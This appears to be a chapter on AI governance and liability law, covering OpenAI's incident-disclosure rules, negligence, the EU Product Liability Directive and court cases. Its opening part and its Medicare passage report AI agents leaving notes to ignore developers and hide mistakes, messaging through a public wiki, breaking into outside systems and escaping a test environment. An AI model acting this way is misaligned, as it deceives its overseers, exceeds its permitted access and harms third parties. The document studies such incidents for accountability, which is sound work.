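In September 2026 OpenAI adopted its own rules for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. The rules cover training, evaluation and deployment, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). Earlier that month, other people had revealed, before OpenAI did, that its agents were using a German wiki as a message board.

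Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected safety incident, which safety and alignment teams then review. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks for disclosure. OpenAI promises to publish an incident within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which often involve other organisations, take longer, but the company may publish an early notice. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if they disagree with a decision not to disclose.

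The first six disclosures included several that state law would probably not have required. In one, an unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore developer messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected notes. In another, models in training left notes telling their future selves to conceal mistakes. These cases happened during training and, as far as is known, harmed nobody. The state laws would cover them only if they involved a model getting around the developer's controls and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

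OpenAI's rules can therefore cover more than the law does, but they are weaker because the company decides what to publish. It can withhold a case without penalty, and outsiders would not know. Laws could cover the same wider range by requiring developers to report less serious cases confidentially, perhaps in batches. Officials could then look for patterns without having to treat each strange note as an emergency.

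### Counting risks in governance documents

Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Repository studied the governance documents in AGORA, the database that includes SB 53. They used a language model to classify each document by which of six lifecycle stages it covers, and compared these stages with the risks and industries that the documents discuss.

Documents mention risks most often at deployment and monitoring, and less often during data collection and processing. A few broad risks, such as security weaknesses, loss of privacy and lack of robustness, appear at all six stages. Risks to society and risks specific to frontier AI get less coverage. The researchers conclude that governance tends to react to problems late and recommend more attention to risk at the data stage.

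That recommendation fits the evidence on proxies, since testers often can't repair a bad label. The counts support it less strongly, because people mostly suffer harm when a system is in use, and a document will naturally mention harm at that stage even if it requires the developer to prevent it earlier. Article 9 works partly in this way, since it requires providers to reconsider their earlier decisions using monitoring data.

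A count of mentions also gives a voluntary guideline as much weight as a binding law. Suppose 90 guidelines mention discrimination at deployment and ten laws require developers to check their training data for it. Deployment gets 90 mentions and training data gets ten, but only the ten laws oblige anyone to act. A count also can't distinguish a duty that regulators enforce from one that everybody ignores.

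The language model may misread some documents too, particularly where a law gives a common word an unusual meaning. Under SB 53, for example, giving a model to an outside evaluator does not count as deploying it. Specialists could estimate the error rate by classifying a random sample of documents themselves. The six stages end with monitoring, so even a perfect classification would not cover duties at retirement.

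## Liability before and after release

Regulators can fine a company for breaking the rules described in the previous section, but a fine does not compensate an injured patient or determine who was to blame. Courts mostly decide compensation and blame under the law of negligence, contract and product liability, or under criminal law, all of which are much older than AI.

### Why blame is hard to assign

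In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The hospital alarm has the same problem. A product manager chose intensive-care transfers as the target, a data engineer left out the nurses' notes, a tester reported a score of 90% and a hospital manager signed the contract. None of them wanted a patient to die unnoticed on the ward, and each can blame the other three.

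Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. She wrote that people tend to treat bugs as inevitable and blame the computer, and that software companies claim ownership of their programs but disclaim liability for them. Among other remedies, she recommended *strict liability* for some software, which makes the producer pay for harm even if nobody proves it was careless.

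The main objection to the many-hands argument is that a person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. If four people could each have questioned the target, all four may deserve serious blame. Thompson himself held that individual officials are responsible for what they knowingly and freely contribute.

Organisations can also reduce the problem by assigning responsibility in advance. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers divide up four tasks: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who do them must get enough money, staff, computing power and information, according to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department. If the alarm company did the same, one manager would be responsible for the risk that transfers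 are a poor target, and somebody else would check that manager's work.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn raise a different problem. People are normally responsible only for what they can foresee and control. If a machine keeps changing its behaviour through experience, neither its maker nor its user can fully predict what it will do, so it may be unfair to blame anyone for some of its actions. Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether such a gap appears depends on what people decide, such as whether to use machines they cannot control and whom to hold responsible for them. A developer who cannot predict an agent's next action may still know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, and can limit what the agent has access to. Matthias's argument also gives little reason to excuse the alarm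 company, because a person chose the target and wrote it down.

Madeleine Clare Elish described a third problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the system's reputation, even if the operator had little control over the system. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447. But the label could also be used to excuse operators, who are sometimes careless. A nurse who reacts slowly to a page after 24 false alarms is much closer to a crumple zone than one who turned off the pager to sleep. To distinguish such cases, investigators have to ask what the operator could have done with the time and information available.

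### Negligence and contract

Someone harmed by a system before its release usually has to sue for *negligence*. They must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

The American judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

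*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that asking clinicians to reread 300 charts would cost the alarm company $20,000. Without this check, there is a 2% chance that the alarm will contribute to a death, which a court would value at $5 million. The expected loss is $100,000, so skipping a check that would probably prevent it is negligent. Courts seldom have such exact numbers, and a 2% risk can look much larger after someone has died. The formula is still useful because it directs attention to precautions the team could have taken, whatever the model did afterwards.

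Negligence law is much better at compensating injuries and damaged property than purely financial losses, which contracts often cover instead. The alarm company and a hospital can agree in advance who will pay for investigations, repairs and lost working time. These terms usually favour whoever has more bargaining power. For example, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. A contract between a company and a hospital cannot take away the rights of a patient who never signed it.

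### Intent and the Medicare case

After an OpenAI agent entered a Medicare statistics portal during an internal test, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said Australia should prosecute the company. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) also quotes a lawyer, Blaine Hattie, who could not tell whether anyone had committed an offence. The most relevant offence was unauthorised access to restricted data, but he considered AI agents "a poor fit" for it. An agent is not a legal person, so in law it cannot intend or know anything. Prosecutors would have to prove that a person or the company had the necessary intent or knowledge, which Hattie expected to be very difficult if the agent did something its operator had neither directed nor foreseen.

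American prosecutors would face similar difficulties. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some legal experts expect an extremely high burden of proof, partly because there is no evidence that companies designed their models to break into other networks.

The programmer mortoray (2026), in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, argues that the break-ins followed foreseeably from deliberate design choices, and that this establishes intent. If each run of an agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of a break-in, three billion runs have about a 95% chance of at least one (1 − e⁻³), so the developer can be nearly sure that somebody will be affected. This can make the argument look stronger, but criminal courts do not usually treat such statistical knowledge as intent, since a carmaker also knows that some people will die in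 its cars. Knowingly taking an unjustified risk is *recklessness*, which is enough for some crimes but not for those that require intent.

A duty-of-care case would not require proof that anyone wanted the break-in. Walsh thought OpenAI could have prevented it simply by disconnecting the computer from the internet, and asked why the company had such poor oversight of agents with internet access. An agent doing online research needs websites, but a developer could give it stored copies or limit it to approved sites, and could check its logs every day. A court could ask whether a reasonable developer would have taken these precautions, given what companies knew in June 2026.

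The answer would be different for a similar test today, because developers have now been warned about giving agents unrestricted internet access. In July OpenAI revealed that one of its systems had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers, and Anthropic later reported break-ins at three other organisations.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, offered Tucker a rough comparison with a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. In many common-law countries the law is stricter, and the keeper of a wild animal is liable even if the cage was locked. Applying the same rule to powerful agents would help people who never agreed to take part in a test, but it would raise the cost of tests that make models safer.

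Developers may also have a duty to warn people after a break-in. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, argues that OpenAI was responsible for telling the Australian government once it discovered the incident, even though the agent had acted in a way the company did not intend. OpenAI waited another 30 days. Matthias's argument cannot excuse that delay, because people at the company decided when to send the warning. But even if a court found OpenAI careless, the known losses would be harder to recover in negligence than compensation for an injury, because they were mainly the costs of investigation and repair.

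### Who faced charges over the Uber crash

The fatal crash in Tempe led to criminal charges against the test car's operator but not against Uber. In March 2019, a prosecutor in Yavapai County, Arizona, found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum.

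This partly fits Elish's description. The operator could have prevented the crash, and she was at fault for watching a show instead of the road. But she had not removed the second crew member, switched off Volvo's emergency braking or designed software that delayed braking by a second. Prosecutors could link her conduct directly to the death. Uber's decisions, however, involved many employees, and it would have been hard to prove that any of them had committed a crime.

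### The EU's new product liability rules

People injured by a released product can often claim under product liability without proving that the maker was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces EU rules from 1985 and explicitly defines software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (9 December in the original text, before a correction in May). Products already on the market stay under the old rules. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), the Directive's preamble confirms that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

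Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published less than four months before the deadline, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December. A directive does not directly bind private companies, so a patient in a late country may have to rely on the old national law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

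An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the maker presented the product and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. If its purpose is to prevent harm, they also consider whether it failed to do so. This last factor is important for the hospital alarm, but a single missed patient would not prove a defect, because an alarm that catches 80% of patients will miss one in five even when it works as described. Evidence that the alarm missed eight of the ten patients who deteriorated but stayed on the ward would be much stronger.

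Courts normally ask whether a product was defective when it went on the market. If the maker keeps control of the product after that, courts ask whether it was defective when that control ended. Being able to send software updates counts as control. The alarm company therefore cannot escape liability by showing that a faulty update created the defect after the sale, or that the alarm became unsafe only because the company failed to send a necessary update. But releasing a better version does not by itself make the old one defective.

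Patients rarely have the evidence they need, such as the test report or the reason for choosing transfers. Once a patient shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may have to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

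The rules on causation can decide a case. Suppose the real alarm sounded for two of ten ward patients, and an alarm with a better target would have sounded for nine, including seven of the eight that the real alarm missed. If prompt care would have saved 60% of such patients, a better alarm would have had a 52.5% chance (7/8 × 0.6) of saving a particular missed patient. A court that requires a cause to be more likely than not would find for the patient's family. If prompt care would have saved only 50%, the chance would be about 44% and the family would lose. Under the Directive, a court presumes the causal link if the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, so the company would have to present evidence like the 44% figure, rather than the family having to disprove it.

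The company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. It would have to prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to do so, either at the time of sale or while it controlled the product. Its own team's knowledge does not matter. The alarm company would probably fail, because clinicians could have found the problem by reading charts, and researchers had published examples of bad proxies years earlier. The defence is more plausible for a new kind of failure in a language model. Member states can restrict the defence, and Finland plans to keep excluding it, according to Reed Smith.

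Several companies may be liable for the same injury, and the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. A firm that supplied the alarm company's prediction software can also be liable, but it has a defence if the defect came from the alarm company's design or instructions. An order to "predict transfers" could be such an instruction. The companies can then dispute how to share the cost.

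The Directive still leaves large gaps. Individuals can claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data, but not for purely financial losses. A government agency in the position of Services Australia could not claim under it. Patients generally have three years to sue after discovering the harm, the defect and who is liable. Their right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, and by then the hospital may have deleted the alarm's logs.

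A maker is also exempt if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Someone hit by a company's test car may therefore have to prove negligence, which would not be necessary if the company had already sold the car. The exemption might not cover a system that a company already uses in its own business in the EU, because under the Directive a first commercial use counts as putting a product into service.

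The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents have intensified the debate about who is responsible for harm, including harm during testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring back such rules.

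### Benavides v. Tesla

In one American case, a jury divided fault between a carmaker and a careless driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

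The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the pretrial evidence. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it did not sound an alert or use its emergency brakes. McGee had pressed the accelerator, raising the speed to 62 mph. He admitted he was responsible for watching the road. In the three months he had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, but Tesla had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot. Tesla told drivers in the manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but let them switch it on elsewhere.

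Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the about $129 million in compensation was more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee had already settled with the victims. Being bystanders helped the victims' case, because in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have received nothing.

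In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending.

The best arguments against the verdict concern what Tesla should have built in 2019. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the victims' lawyers said the car should have had three more features: a block on Autopilot outside suitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber, a business federation, replies that these were not standard in 2019 and that Florida law judges a product by the knowledge available when it was made. It also warns that braking for more hazards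 would cause more false alarms, a problem that had also worried Uber, and that these could lead to rear-end collisions.

This is a strong argument about braking but a weaker one about restricting Autopilot to suitable roads. The car already limited Autopilot to 45 mph off highways, so its software could distinguish between types of road. But the victims' experts accepted that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and he might have dropped his phone in any car. The jury had to decide whether Autopilot had made him complacent.

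Under the new EU rules, if a court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation despite McGee's mistakes. Tesla might then have recovered part of it from McGee under national law. The Directive does not provide for punitive damages.

### One wrong metric at three stages

Suppose someone discovers the hospital alarm's poor target in a laboratory test, in a pilot on one ward, or after the company has sold the alarm to many hospitals. The company's mistake is the same in all three cases, but different people could have known about it and corrected it.

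| | Laboratory test | Pilot with patients | After sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the metric? | The company | The company, and the hospital accepted it | The company, and each buyer accepted it |
| Who could have known? | The company, by rereading charts | Also the hospital, which knew that it was short of beds | Also other hospitals, and the company had data from use |
| Who could have changed it? | The company | The company, while the hospital could keep its usual checks or stop the pilot | The company, by an update, while hospitals could only add checks or stop using the alarm |
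| Who was harmed? | Nobody outside the company | Patients whose nurses relied on the alarm | Patients in many hospitals |
| Which legal route is open? | None for patients, though a customer might sue over a delay | Negligence, any compensation scheme for the trial, and probably product liability | Product liability against the company and negligence against a careless hospital |

If the laboratory test leads the company to change the target, the test has worked, and there is little reason to blame anyone. If the company sells the alarm without changing the target, the test report becomes evidence that the company knew about the fault. A manager who read the report and approved the sale is then more to blame than the person who originally chose the target in good faith.

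The Directive may cover patients in the pilot, because it applies to products supplied in the course of business, even free of charge. A court might treat a formal clinical trial differently. The hospital shares the blame if it reduced its usual checks before anyone knew whether the alarm worked. A nurse who followed the hospital's instructions could not have changed the metric and probably had no way of knowing it was wrong.

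After the system is sold, each hospital sees only a few unexpected deaths, while the company can compare results from all the hospitals. The company is therefore best placed to find the pattern, and only it can change the system's target. Its responsibility grows after release, even though it made the original mistake long before.

These cases suggest that people are responsible for a fault to the extent that they could have known about it and done something about it. Patients should not have to wait for compensation until a court has applied that rule to every employee. The provider can pay the patient first, then recover part of the cost from others who were at fault.

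### A deployer that uses the system for something else

Suppose a hospital short of beds starts sending patients home when their alarm score is low. The company sold the alarm for calling nurses and warned in the instructions against using it to decide discharges. A patient with a low score goes home and dies. The score was low partly because doctors had seldom transferred similar patients to intensive care.

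Most of the blame belongs to the hospital, which chose the new purpose, had read the warning and could have kept its usual discharge checks. The company chose the target but not its use for this decision. If the company could not reasonably have expected the new use, the alarm may not be defective under the Directive. If the hospital also changed the software substantially and put the new version into service, it could count as a manufacturer itself.

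The answer changes if the company's usage logs show that 20 hospitals discharge patients soon after a low score. The company then knows about the practice and could warn the hospitals directly, hide low scores or refuse to renew their licences, so a sentence in the manual is no longer enough. Tesla was in a similar position because it told drivers in the manual where to use the steering feature, but its software let them use it elsewhere. In Europe, the patient's family could then have a claim against the company for the full loss, and the company could try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law.

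What the company *could* have known matters, because a rule based only on actual knowledge would reward it for never looking at its logs. But this doesn't require a provider to watch everything its customers do. A small company whose alarm runs entirely on a hospital's own computers may have no usage logs, and the hospital may have good reasons not to share patients' records. In that case the company could reasonably rely on giving a clear warning and asking customers each year how they use the score. A hospital that answered falsely would bear most of the blame for what followed.
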